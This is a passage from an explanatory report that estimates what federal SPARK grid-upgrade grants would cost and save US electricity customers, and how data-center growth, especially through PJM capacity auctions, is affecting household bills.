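Sensors and software cost more per year for each dollar invested because they don't last as long. With a ten-year life, depreciation is 10 percent of the investment each year, and the total annual cost is nearly 20 percent. But sensors are probably a small part of SPARK's cost. PPL paid roughly $1 million to equip 31 miles of line, and at that price 21,000 miles would cost about $700 million, or 13 percent of the program. Including them would raise the average annual cost for the whole program to about 13 percent of the investment, so 12 percent is a fair round number for the early years.

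Transmission costs usually reach customers quickly. Most large transmission owners have a FERC-approved formula that updates their rates every year without a full rate case. FERC also lets some of them charge a return on money spent on a line while it is still being built, so a household could start paying for an upgrade before the line carries any extra power.

Distribution costs reach bills more slowly, through rate cases before the state commission. In its latest case, PPL sought about $13 a month more from a typical household to fund an estimated $300 million of investment, according to Audacy's *PPL seeks rate increase to fund grid upgrades*. The increase that took effect on 1 July 2026 was smaller, about $7 a month, according to NewsRadio 790 WAEB's *PPL Rate Increase Takes Effect for Allentown Customers* (2026). At 12 percent a year, $300 million of investment costs $36 million annually,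 or $2 a month for each of PPL's 1.5 million customers, so most of the $7 must cover other costs. PPL's SPARK project is a transmission line, so its cost would be added to this increase.

### What happens to the grant money

A utility normally earns no return on a grant. FERC's accounting rules require it to subtract such contributions from the recorded cost of the equipment. If a line costs $143 million and the federal government pays half, only $71.5 million enters the rate base, and customers pay no profit or depreciation on the rest.

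The grant also halves what shareholders earn on the project. On the table's assumptions, they would earn about $7.2 million in the first year if the utility paid for the whole line, and $3.6 million with the grant. A utility that was sure regulators would approve the full cost might therefore prefer not to take the grant. A grant is more attractive if the utility doubts regulators will approve the full cost, or if it has more projects than it can finance.

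Taxes make a grant worth slightly less to customers than its headline amount. Since the 2017 tax law, corporations have generally had to count government grants as income. At the federal rate of 21 percent, a utility would owe about $15 million on a $71.5 million grant. It can then deduct the full cost of the line, including the part the government paid for, but only over about 15 years. That delay costs it $5 million or $6 million in today's money, and regulators usually let utilities pass such costs on to customers.

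City-owned utilities don't pay federal income tax, and most cooperatives are exempt as well. A cooperative can lose its exemption if too much of its income comes from outside its membership, but Congress changed the law in 2019 so that government grants no longer count towards that limit.

### Cooperatives, public utilities and state agencies

Cooperatives and public utilities have no outside shareholders, so their customers pay no profit on the investment. These utilities usually borrow the money and repay it from rates. Repaying a 40-year loan at 5 percent interest takes 5.8 percent of the amount borrowed each year, and upkeep brings that to about 7 percent. The $400 million estimate is therefore too high for whatever part of the $3.35 billion these utilities provide.

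Small cooperatives have fewer members to share the cost. The smallest award the department expected to make was $10 million, which at a 25 percent cost share implies a project of about $13.3 million, with the cooperative paying $3.3 million. At 7 percent a year, that costs about $233,000 annually, or nearly $12 per member for a cooperative with 20,000 members. Without the lower cost share, each member would pay more than $23 a year.

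At 7 percent, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) would pay about $5.6 million a year for its $80 million share, or a little over 50 cents for each of the 10 million people it supplies.

State agencies don't usually own transmission lines, and they have no electricity customers. They can pass the federal money to utilities, which provide the matching funds and recover them as they would any other investment. A state could instead pay the match from its own budget, at taxpayers' expense. Ohio is relying on its utilities to provide the match.

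### Which customers pay

FERC requires customers to pay for transmission roughly in line with the benefits they receive, but each region applies this rule differently. PJM spreads half the cost of its largest regional lines across all its customers, according to their peak demand. It divides the other half according to which areas' customers use the line. For smaller lines that PJM itself requires, it usually divides the whole cost by use. When a utility chooses a project for its own reasons, such as replacing old towers, customers in that utility's zone pay the whole cost.

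The savings from an upgrade may therefore go to people who did not pay for it. Suppose a utility replaces an old line in its own zone, which costs its customers $8 million a year. The new line carries more cheap power, which saves customers $10 million a year, but $6 million of that goes to a neighboring zone. The project saves $2 million a year overall, yet customers in the utility's own zone pay $4 million more than they save.

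Costs are even harder to divide when a line crosses from one region to another, because two sets of rules apply. The Department of Energy invited Grid Innovation applicants to develop shared ways of allocating these costs. A grant makes agreement easier by leaving less cost to divide.

Households can also pay a larger share of the cost than their share of electricity use, because utilities often divide transmission costs by demand at the busiest hours, when homes are running air conditioning or heating. If households paid half the cost of SPARK's upgrades instead of just under two-fifths, they would pay an average of $5 a year instead of $4.

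Ohio's official consumer advocate, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, has challenged how much utilities can recover. It objected to the extra half-point of return that utilities receive for joining a regional market, because Ohio law already requires them to belong to one. A federal appeals court ruled against the utilities in January 2025. In 2023, the advocate also complained to FERC that Ohio's utilities were charging customers for local transmission projects that no independent body had reviewed for need. Neither case concerned SPARK, but the 2023 complaint would apply to any SPARK project that a utility chose on its own.

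### What individual projects would cost

Ohio's project will cost $273 million in total. The department is providing a $136 million grant and Ohio's utilities are providing the other $137 million, according to The Vindicator's *Ohio’s electric infrastructure to get $273M upgrade* (2026). Shillcock (2026), in *Federal government to invest more than $100 million in Ohio's electric grid*, also reported that private investment would match the federal money.

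*DeWine Announces $273 Million U.S. DOE Grant to Upgrade Ohio's Electric Grid* lists $137 million for the state utility commission, which is probably the same federal half, rounded up. At 12 percent a year, the utilities' share would cost customers about $16 million annually, or roughly $1.40 for each person in Ohio.

Pitch Aeronautics is the lead applicant on a project with Ameren, a utility company in Missouri and Illinois, and a city-owned utility in Farmington, New Mexico. Pitch plans to install weather-based sensors on Ameren's lines. Ameren will also replace the wires on two high-voltage segments and expects to more than double their capacity in any weather. The application requests $37.0 million towards the $75.6 million project, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Department of Energy Selects Pitch Aeronautics for Grid Upgrade Plan* (2026). The other $38.5 million would cost about $4.6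 million a year, or less than $2 a year for each of Ameren's roughly 2.4 million electricity customers.

PPL must match its grant with at least $71.5 million, which would cost customers about $8.6 million a year. If customers in PPL's own zone paid all of that, and households paid in proportion to their electricity use, a typical household would pay about $2.50 a year.

| Project | Federal money | Recipients' share | Cost to customers in an early year |
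|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio utility commission | $136 million | $137 million | about $16 million |
| TVA | about $80 million | about $80 million | about $6 million |
| PPL, Montour | $71.5 million | at least $71.5 million | at least $8.6 million |
| Ameren and Pitch Aeronautics | $37.0 million | $38.5 million | about $4.6 million |

(The table uses 7 percent a year for TVA and 12 percent for the others.)

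The Three Corners Connector, by contrast, would be a new line. The developer Grid United plans to build it between Colorado and Oklahoma to link the eastern and western US grids, which normally exchange very little power. Pattanaik gave no figure for its grant, which may be part of the money for the Colorado or Oklahoma state agencies. Levy and Daly report that both states' projects are expected to improve regional grids. Of the $810 million for the four state agencies, $674 million is left for Colorado, Indiana and Oklahoma after Ohio's share.

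A line like this probably costs well over $1 billion, so even the largest expected grant would cover only a small part. That would help explain why SPARK's recipients are paying 64 percent of the total. A developer with no customers of its own typically sells the right to use its line. Utilities that buy that right would charge their customers for it, and households served by other utilities would pay nothing directly.

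None of these recipients appears to have promised a specific reduction in bills. Ameren told customers that congestion can keep cheaper electricity from reaching them, but EconoTimes reports that the company has not estimated what they might save. Jenifer French, who chairs Ohio's utility commission, said the funding would let the state "responsibly and affordably enhance the grid." PPL Electric Utilities makes the general argument in *Financial and operational responsibility powers safe, reliable and affordable energy* that early investment avoids bigger costs later. Ameren's caution is the most useful to households because it separates the expected benefit to the grid from savings that nobody has yet calculated.

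### Would the work have happened anyway?

If a utility would have upgraded a line without federal help, its customers would have paid the full cost and received the same savings on power, so the grant only reduces what they pay. If the utility would not have upgraded the line, the grant gives customers a new benefit, but they also have to pay the utility's share of the cost.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright did not know which was true of the SPARK projects, but he said many were already under consideration. This suggests that some grants will bring work forward rather than make it possible.

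PPL was already planning major work on at least one line from Montour. According to the Pennsylvania PUC, the state's utility commission, PPL presented a rebuild of its Montour–Saegers line to PJM's planners in October 2020 as part of a plan to address problems with COR-TEN, a weathering steel. PPL considered three repairs that sounded cheaper, two of which included new wires, and estimated that they would cost between $181.6 million and $256.1 million over 45 years. It rejected all three and chose to rebuild the line. *Letter of Notification Of PPL Electric Utilities Corporation* (Lent, 2025) asked the state to approve the rebuild in May 2025, ten months before SPARK opened.

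The Montour–Saegers line may not be the one in PPL's SPARK project, although its name and location in northern Pennsylvania fit. If it is, customers would probably have paid for most of the work without SPARK, and the $71.5 million grant would save them about $8.6 million a year. But the grant might pay for better wire than PPL had originally planned, in which case some of the extra capacity would go beyond that plan.

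Before Ohio won its grant, it had also passed a 2025 law to prepare for these technologies, and its utility commission had published a report on where they could help. Without the grant, some of the upgrades might therefore have gone ahead later, at customers' expense.

The program's rules don't settle the question either. The department asked applicants to explain what difference federal money would make to their projects, but it has not published the answers. Projects in the Grid Resilience track had to "replace or supplement existing hardening or reliability efforts," which does not rule out work a utility had already planned. The department also limited each award in that track to $100 million or the amount the applicant had spent on resilience over the previous three years, which favored utilities that were already spending heavily.

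New wires are more likely than sensors to depend on a grant. Sensors are cheap enough that a utility without them probably has a reason other than money. A $143 million reconductoring project is much harder to finance and to justify to regulators.

### When customers come out ahead

If all 31 projects would have gone ahead anyway, the $1.9 billion in grants saves customers about $230 million a year at first. That is $2.30 a year for each of 100 million people, or a little over $2 on a household's bill after subtracting businesses' share. Customers get this reduction even if the upgrades don't lower the price of power.

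If none of the projects would have gone ahead without the grants, customers gain only if the savings that reach them exceed about $400 million a year. If customers had to pay for the full $5.25 billion, those savings would have to exceed $630 million a year, or 12 percent of the total.

The department's goal of a ten-year payback implies total savings of $525 million a year. Customers would get the $400 million a year they need to break even only if they received at least 77 percent of those savings. They would in most regulated states, but they might not in PJM, where customers have recently been getting back about 55 percent of congestion rent. The table shows customers' yearly gain or loss across the whole program, assuming none of the work would otherwise have happened.

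| Payback period | Total savings per year | If customers get all the savings | If customers get 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1,050 million | gain $648 million | gain $176 million |
| 10 years | $525 million | gain $123 million | lose $113 million |
| 15 years | $350 million | lose $52 million | lose $210 million |

With a ten-year payback, an average household gains or loses only about $1 a year. The 55 percent column applies to upgrades whose savings all turn into congestion rent. Customers would do better where an upgrade lowers the market price, reduces capacity costs or lets a utility avoid a more expensive project.

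These figures are also for the early years. The yearly cost of the wires falls over time, so customers who lose a little at first could save money later if the line still relieves congestion. New demand could use up the extra capacity before then.

The truth probably lies between these two extremes. Suppose half the work, measured by cost, would have happened anyway. The grants for that half would save customers $114 million a year, but customers would pay $201 million a year for the utilities' share of the other half. The projects in that other half would have to save customers more than $87 million a year for the whole program to lower bills. That is achievable, because $87 million is less than 1 percent of the country's yearly congestion costs. But most of the benefit would come from federal taxpayers covering costs that customers would otherwise have paid.

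Bringing a project forward has a similar effect. If a grant speeds up an upgrade by two years, customers start paying the utility's share and getting the savings two years earlier. After that, they pay less for a line they would have had anyway.

### The cost to taxpayers

The $1.9 billion comes from federal taxpayers, including those in the 24 states without a SPARK project. That is $5 to $6 for each person in the country. If the government borrows the money at 4.5 percent, the interest is about $85 million a year. With the $400 million that customers pay, the yearly cost is about $485 million, a little less than the $525 million the projects would save each year if they paid for themselves in ten years.

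There is a reasonable case for using federal money. The government can borrow more cheaply than a utility can raise money from shareholders, so the same wire costs the public less in total. Higher earners also pay a larger share of federal taxes than of electricity charges, so a grant is easier on poorer households than a rate increase. But a grant for work that a utility had already decided to do adds nothing to the grid, and people in other states help pay for it. Congress authorized the money in 2021, so the alternative might have been a different grid project rather than lower taxes.

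Customers could also have to pay part of the federal share if the department withdraws a grant. *DOE project terminations* (2025), from House Appropriations Committee Democrats, listed energy awards the department had marked for cancellation, including $70 million for Xcel Energy, $27 million for the Tri-State cooperative and $19 million for Otter Tail Power. A utility that loses its grant can abandon the upgrade or ask regulators to let it charge customers for the missing money. For PPL, replacing the full $71.5 million would double its project's yearly cost to about $17 million.

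## How much are AI data centers raising household bills?

Data centers add roughly $10 a month to the average household bill in the PJM market through capacity prices alone. The main national statistical study, which covers the years up to 2024, finds no increase and possibly a small decrease. Both results can be right because data centers raise prices most where power plants are scarce, and PJM's capacity prices jumped only in 2025.

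None of these estimates separates AI from other data center work, such as storing files and streaming video. AI is driving much of the recent growth, but nobody has published its exact share of the cost.

### How fast prices are rising

The table gives average residential prices from the November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). The 2026 figure is partly a forecast, and the 2027 figure is entirely a forecast. The last column assumes that a household uses 860 kilowatt-hours a month in every year.

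| Year | Cents per kilowatt-hour | Increase on the year before | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16.5 | – | $142 |
| 2025 | 17.2 | 4.2% | $148 |
| 2026 | 18.2 | 5.8% | $157 |
| 2027 | 18.7 | 2.7% | $161 |

By 2027 the household would pay $19 a month more than in 2024. If SPARK's projects pay for themselves in ten years, they might save it about $5 a year.

Electricity prices rose 6.9 percent in the year to November 2025, while consumer prices overall rose 2.7 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Electricity prices rose in November against backdrop of surging energy demand*. The gap has since narrowed. Overall prices rose 4.2 percent in the year to May 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Electricity prices rose 4.0 percent in the year to June and 4.4 percent in the year to September, according to the agency's *Consumer Price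 Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026).

The rise in electricity prices now stands out less from overall inflation, partly because higher gasoline prices have pushed overall inflation up. Gasoline cost 37 percent more in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Over a longer period, the national increase looks modest. Utility Dive reports the main findings of *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a federal research center. After adjusting for inflation, the average price for all customers was 3 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019, but 6 percent lower than in 2010. Without that adjustment, household prices rose 33 percent between 2019 and 2025, more than the 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industrial ones.

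The differences between states are much larger. Between 2019 and 2025, inflation-adjusted prices rose more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in California and more than 4 cents in Maine. They rose more than 2 cents in New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts, Maryland, Connecticut and Rhode Island. A 2-cent increase adds about $17 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 860 kilowatt-hours a month.

More recently, rates have risen fastest in parts of PJM. In the year to November 2025, average rates rose 25.9 percent in Washington, D.C., 20.3 percent in Pennsylvania and 18.6 percent in Ohio, according to Utility Dive. Those figures appear to include businesses, since the national increase reported with them was 6.8 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for households. In May 2026, EIA expected the biggest residential increases over the next two years to be on the East Coast, at up to 7 percent a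 year, according to Facilities Dive.

### How a data center changes other customers' bills

Data centers used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024, and their consumption had more than doubled in five years, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). EPRI projects that their share will reach 9 to 17 percent by 2030.

A new data center can raise the wholesale price of electricity for everyone who buys in the same market. Suppose buyers need 100,000 megawatt-hours in a given hour, and the most expensive plant needed to supply them charges $40 per megawatt-hour. New data centers add 2,000 megawatt-hours of demand, which requires a plant that charges $45. The price rises to $45 for all buyers, so the existing buyers together pay $500,000 more for that hour. If the higher price lasted all month and suppliers passed it on, a household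 using 860 kilowatt-hours would pay an extra $4.30.

Capacity prices rise for everyone in the same way when power plants are scarce. High prices should encourage developers to build, but a new plant takes years to finish, and data centers can open sooner.

Data centers also need new lines and substations. A utility usually charges a customer for equipment that serves only that customer, but it often spreads the cost of strengthening the wider network across all its customers.

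But a large customer also helps pay for equipment that already exists. Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. It spends $1 billion a year on costs that don't depend on sales, such as wires and existing power plants, plus 4 cents per kilowatt-hour on fuel and purchased power, so its average price is 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and all customers pay the average price.

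| Situation | New fixed costs per year | Fuel and purchased power, per kWh | Average price per kWh | Household pays per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | – | 4 cents | 14.0 cents | $120 |
| Plenty of spare capacity | $100 million | 4 cents | 13.2 cents | $113 |
| Same fixed costs, but power is scarce | $100 million | 5 cents | 14.2 cents | $122 |
| Power is scarce and the utility must build a lot | $300 million | 5 cents | 15.8 cents | $136 |

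The same data center can lower a household's bill by $7 a month or raise it by $16, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has.

The effect on other customers also depends on the price the data center pays, and large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than homes do. When there is plenty of spare capacity, the data center in the example adds $180 million a year to the utility's costs, or 9 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses. Other customers gain if it pays more than that and lose if it pays less.

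### What data centers add in PJM

PJM's capacity price rose more than ninefold in a single auction and has stayed high since, according to yearly prices in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates that data centers account for $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction, held in July 2026, according to Utility Dive. Its estimate for the previous auction was $6.5 billion, or 40 percent, Utility Dive reports.

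| Year covered (June to May) | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Due to data centers | Per household, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | – | – | – |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $30.8 billion for the two years to May 2027 | $16.6 billion for the two years (54%) | $10–13 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | included above | included above | $10–13 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) | $8–10 |
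| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) | $7–10 |

(The combined figures for 2025–26 and 2026–27 come from subtracting the two later auctions from the monitor's four-auction totals of $63.6 billion and $29.4 billion.)

The last column shows each household's share of the data center cost, assuming PJM's 67 million people live 2.5 to a household. The lower figure assumes that households pay in proportion to the electricity they buy, which is just under 40% of the total. The higher figure assumes they pay half, because capacity costs, like transmission costs, often depend on demand at the busiest hours. Businesses, including the data centers themselves, pay the rest.

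Even the lowest figure, $7 a month, is about $85 a year. That is many times what SPARK is likely to save a household.

Some households pay less than this. Utilities that own power plants or have long-term contracts don't pay the auction price on all their supply, so customers don't pay the full $16.4 billion, as PJM (2026) noted when it announced the July result. These arrangements protect households in West Virginia, for example, much more than those in Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

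The monitor compares each auction's actual cost with what it would have cost if PJM had left data centers out of the demand forecast, assuming the same power plants were on offer. If PJM had been forecasting lower demand for years, some owners would probably have closed plants, leaving less capacity than the comparison assumes, so the estimates may be somewhat too high. But they leave out whatever data centers add to energy prices and transmission costs, and Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that customers are paying for those too.

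Data centers' share of the cost has fallen since the first two auctions for two reasons. Temporary price caps held down the price in each of the last three auctions, so additional demand could not raise it further. The estimated cost without data centers also rose, from an average of about $7 billion a year in the first two auctions to $10 billion in the latest.

At the 2024–25 price, the capacity PJM bought in July would have cost about $1.5 billion, which is $14.9 billion less than it did. Data centers account for $6.3 billion of that difference, or 42 percent. Plant closures, other growth in demand and stricter rules on how much capacity each plant can sell probably account for most of the rest.

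Households will also pay for data centers that don't exist yet. Of the $6.5 billion in the 2027–28 auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centers that developers had not built but could finish in time. Customers start paying in June 2027, whether or not the data centers have opened. If developers cancel some of them, customers will have paid for capacity that wasn't needed.

High prices have not yet brought enough new supply. In the auction for 2027–28, PJM bought enough capacity for a 14.4 percent reserve, short of its 20 percent target. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the gap to a surge in data center demand and supply-chain problems. The July auction fell short by slightly more, about 6.8 gigawatts. New Jersey's regulator says investors are wary because nobody knows how many data centers will be built, and because PJM may change the market's rules.

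Capacity is only part of PJM's rising costs. Wholesale power in the region cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54 percent from $43.5 billion in 2024, according to Utility Dive. In its October outlook, EIA expected PJM's wholesale energy prices to rise another 41 percent in 2026. Data centers contributed to that increase, but so did a severe winter storm and a hot summer.

### What national studies have found

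Nationally, electricity prices have tended to rise less in states where demand grew. Ryan Wiser and others at LBNL reported this pattern in 2025, and Watten and colleagues describe it as consistent with utilities spreading fixed costs over more sales. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and they use over 20 percent of its electricity, yet its prices rose at about the average rate between 2019 and 2024.

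LBNL's finding is a correlation, and prices could be affecting demand rather than the reverse. High prices encourage customers to install solar panels and buy less from the utility, which then has to recover the same fixed costs from fewer sales. California has about 20.5 gigawatts of solar panels on homes and businesses. Utility Dive reports that falling sales magnified price increases in California, New York and New England. Developers may also put data centers where they expect power to stay cheap.

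LBNL's data run through 2025, so they include only seven months of PJM's higher capacity prices. Many households on fixed-price contracts were not yet paying the full increase.

Watten and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of data centers on electricity prices. They needed a factor that attracts data centers to a state but is otherwise unrelated to its electricity prices, and they chose the interstate highway network that federal planners drew up in 1947. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often follow highways, so states with more planned highway gained more data centers. Highways also affect population and economic output, so the researchers adjusted for both. They then used data from 48 states to estimate how residential prices responded to the growth in data centers that the highway plan predicted.

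The table gives their main estimates. The last column applies each estimate to the growth in data centers in the average household's state between 2019 and 2024, and to the average 2024 bill of $142.

| Method | Effect on residential prices of 10% more data center capacity | Effect on a monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within each state, 2015–2024 | –0.03% | about 70 cents lower |
| Highway method, 2015–2024 | –0.35% | about $8 lower |
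| Highway method, 2019–2024 | –0.17% | about $4 lower |

All three estimates show slightly lower prices, which is fairly good evidence that data centers did not raise the average household's bill before 2025. The size of the reduction is much less certain. The researchers prefer the $8 estimate, but it relies on highways being a good predictor of data centers, and that link was weaker than economists like by the usual statistical test. The link was stronger for 2019–2024, when the estimated effect was half as large.

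Highway mileage also depends on a state's size, which could affect electricity prices in other ways, such as by leaving more room for wind farms. Because the highway plan never changes, the method can only compare states within the same region. Texas and California are each their own region, so two of the most important states for data centers contribute almost nothing to the result.

The researchers also checked whether households were subsidizing businesses. In states where electricity sales to businesses grew by 10 percent, residential prices tended to be about 1 percent lower, the opposite of what a widespread subsidy would produce. But this is also a correlation, and a state average could hide individual utilities that undercharged data centers.

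When the researchers looked only at year-to-year changes, the effect of data centers was almost zero. They suggest the benefit takes time because utilities first have to build cheaper plants and make fuller use of their wires. A household near a new data center is therefore unlikely to see a lower bill right away.

Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, which utilities help fund, and utilities profit from growth in demand. But they also warn that shortages could reverse their result. Gas turbine manufacturers have long backlogs, transformers are hard to get, tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and federal approvals for wind and solar projects have stalled. Each of these raises the cost of new supply, and the reduction depends on new supply being cheap.

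### A forecast for Texas

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much less encouraging result for the years ahead. The researchers modeled what would happen in Texas if developers completed all 371 announced data center projects, which together would use up to 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. They used the model to find the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and lines, then estimated the effect on wholesale prices and transmission charges from May to October.

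In the main case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $14 a month for a home using 860 kilowatt-hours. Texas homes use more than that in summer, so many would pay more. About 68 percent of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and 32 percent from new transmission.

| Assumption | Increase per kWh | Increase per month at 860 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, 2023 weather | 1.64 cents | $14 |
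| Range across five years of weather | 1.28–2.26 cents | $11–19 |
| Developers can build gas plants next to data centers | 0.92 cents | $8 |

The full 38.9 gigawatts is unlikely to be built by 2030, since developers often cancel or delay projects they have announced. But with only a quarter of the data centers, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 0.67 cents, 60 percent of what it would be with all of them. Households could therefore face a noticeable rise even if most projects never open.

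The estimate also depends on how much prices rise when supplies are tight. Texas has a rule that raises wholesale prices as reserves run low. When Zhou and colleagues included it, the wholesale part of the increase ranged from 0.81 to 2.89 cents, depending on the year's weather.

In the model, the plants and batteries needed to serve the data centers cost an average of $16.7 billion a year if new gas plants could go only on existing sites and nobody built new transmission lines. Allowing new lines as well cut the total to $4.5 billion. That supports the general case for a stronger grid, although the model added far more capacity than SPARK will provide in Texas.

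The Texas forecast and the national study don't contradict each other. Developers added about 21 gigawatts of data centers nationwide between 2015 and 2024, and the Texas forecast is for nearly twice that much in one state by 2030. Demand on the state's main grid now ranges from about 35 to 85 gigawatts. A power system that absorbed earlier growth with little trouble could still struggle with growth on that scale.

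### Other reasons bills are rising

Local distribution networks are a major cause of rising bills almost everywhere. *Caught in the Current* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, reports a large increase in distribution spending between 2021 and 2025. Rhodium expects spending to stay high through 2030 as utilities replace old equipment, prepare for extreme weather and serve new demand. Utilities asked regulators for $18 billion in rate increases in 2025, and regulators have recently approved 64 percent of the money requested. If they approve the same share of the 2025 requests, those requests alone would add about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $2.50 a month for the average household.

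Storms and wildfires explain some of the largest state increases. California's average electricity price rose nearly 40 percent between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs such as clearing vegetation, burying lines and insuring against damage. In 2025, Maine customers paid for repairs from the previous year's storms.

Natural gas produces about 40 percent of US electricity, so its price affects bills quickly. The main US gas price was $3.79 per million British thermal units in November 2025, up from about $2 a year earlier. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million of these units to produce a megawatt-hour, so the increase added roughly $12.50 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Where gas plants set the market price and suppliers passed on the whole increase, a household would have paid almost $11 a month more, about as much as data centers add through PJM's capacity market.

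Data centers also affect gas prices, but probably only slightly so far. Watten and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of the gas the country used in 2024 went to generating power for data centers. Rhodium Group gives more weight to exports, which tie the US price more closely to events abroad. EIA expects power plants to pay 19 percent less for gas in 2027, which is probably one reason it forecasts a smaller rise in household prices that year.

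State policies can raise or lower bills. Maine pays subscribers to community solar projects for the power the projects send to the grid, and other customers cover part of the cost. In California, households with solar panels avoid some of the charges that fund the grid, so other customers pay more. Federal tax credits for existing nuclear plants lowered generation costs in North Carolina.

### Why a regional increase can disappear in the national average

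PJM's data center costs are large for the people who pay them but small when averaged across the country. Spread over all the electricity Americans buy, $6.3 billion comes to 0.16 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $1.35 a month for an average household, which is less than 1 percent of the average bill. Lower prices elsewhere can easily offset that increase in the national average. EIA expected wholesale prices in part of the Northwest to drop 23 percent in 2026 while PJM's rose.

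Timing also explains much of the difference. Watten and colleagues used data up to 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Until then, the region had enough power plants to serve new data centers without a large price increase.

State comparisons can also miss costs that cross state lines. A data center in Virginia adds to demand across PJM, so it can raise the capacity price in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Virginia's largest utility owns many of its power plants, which shields its customers from part of that increase. A researcher who compared the states would see an ordinary price increase in Virginia and a sharp one in Pennsylvania, and might conclude that data centers don't raise prices. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighboring states, but the result was inconclusive because highways predicted data centers poorly in that test.

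Both effects can appear on the same household bill. PPL Electric Utilities told Levy and Daly that two data centers opened in its territory in 2026, six more were under construction, and peak demand could grow fivefold by 2032. If data centers pay their full share of PPL's network costs, delivery charges for homes could fall. The generation part of the bill could still rise because PPL's customers depend on PJM for capacity.

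### What each side argues

Technology companies say they will pay the costs they create. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. The best evidence in their favor is the finding that data centers did not raise average residential prices through 2024. The data center company TeraWulf would also provide $100 million in winter bill credits for households if Kentucky regulators approve a plan by the utility Kentucky Power, according to EconoTimes.

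A company can keep such a promise far more easily for its own substation than for its effect on the capacity price. PJM buys capacity for all its customers in a single auction, so a data center that pays its own bill in full still raises the price for everyone else. Bowring told Utility Dive that companies cannot meet the White House pledge under PJM's current rules.

Utilities argue that new customers help pay for the grid, and that most of their spending would be necessary even without them. LBNL's data support the first claim, and the costs of storms, wildfires and old equipment support the second. But Facilities Dive reports that East Coast utilities named rising demand as one reason for higher rates, along with fuel prices and protection against extreme weather. Investor-owned utilities also earn a return on what they build for data centers, so their interests don't always match those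 of households.

Consumer advocates want PJM to leave data centers out of the forecast for its next auction, and their strongest evidence comes from the capacity market. The monitor's figure of $29.4 billion over four auctions works out to more than $400 per household in the region, even on the lower assumption about households' share.

Advocates also point to the households least able to afford an increase. LBNL found that a third of households earning under $50,000 a year spend at least 5 percent of their income on electricity, and bills have taken a growing share of income since 2023, especially among the poorest fifth. In July, EIA forecast that wholesale prices would be 8 percent lower over the summer, but Mark Wolfe, who heads an association of state energy-assistance officials, expected little relief for families. Walton (2026) reported in *US wholesale power prices to decline 8% this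 summer* that extreme heat was likely to cancel out the savings. By October, EIA expected wholesale prices for all of 2026 to be 11 percent higher than in 2025.

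## Will data center growth use up the gains, and who pays to serve it?

Within a few years, data centers could use up the capacity that SPARK adds in the places where demand is growing fastest. Household bills there might not fall, though they would probably be lower than if the same data centers had arrived without the upgrades. State and federal regulators are trying to make data centers pay for the lines and substations they need, but those rules do little to stop data centers from raising the market price of power for everyone else.

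### What a data center does to an upgraded line

In the earlier example, area B uses 1,000 megawatts, and an upgrade lets it import 750 megawatts of cheap power instead of 600. Suppose a 150-megawatt data center then opens in B. The line is already full, so B's own plants have to supply the extra power. Their output rises from 250 megawatts back to the 400 they produced before the upgrade.

Suppose, as before, that power costs $60 a megawatt-hour from 300 megawatts of B's plants and $90 from an old 100-megawatt plant. The most expensive plant running sets the price. If the data center had come without the upgrade, B would have needed another 150 megawatts, say from oil-burning plants at $120 a megawatt-hour.

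| Situation | B's demand | Imports | B's own plants | Market price in B | Original customers pay, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 1,000 MW | 600 MW | 400 MW | $90 | $90,000 |
| Upgrade only | 1,000 MW | 750 MW | 250 MW | $60 | $60,000 |
| Upgrade and data center | 1,150 MW | 750 MW | 400 MW | $90 | $90,000 |
| Data center only | 1,150 MW | 600 MW | 550 MW | $120 | $120,000 |

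The data center cancels the $30,000 an hour that B's original customers had gained. They still pay $30,000 an hour less than they would have paid with the data center and no upgrade, but their bills are no lower than before the upgrade.

Customers do slightly better where a regulated utility charges everyone its average cost. In B, that average falls from $45 to $37.50 a megawatt-hour after the upgrade, then rises to about $43 when the data center opens, so the original customers keep roughly a quarter of the saving. If the data center opened without the upgrade, the average would reach nearly $55.

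A 150-megawatt data center would also eliminate the capacity saving. In the earlier capacity example, the upgrade let B do without 150 megawatts from its most expensive local plants. The data center would add about 173 megawatts to B's requirement, including a 15 percent reserve. B would then need more local capacity than it did before the upgrade, and the local price would return to at least $250 per megawatt per day.

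If the data center opened in area A, next to the cheap plants, it would use up power that A could otherwise export. A would then have to run its $40 plants to fill the upgraded line, so the extra imports would save B less.

### Comparing 23 gigawatts with the expected growth

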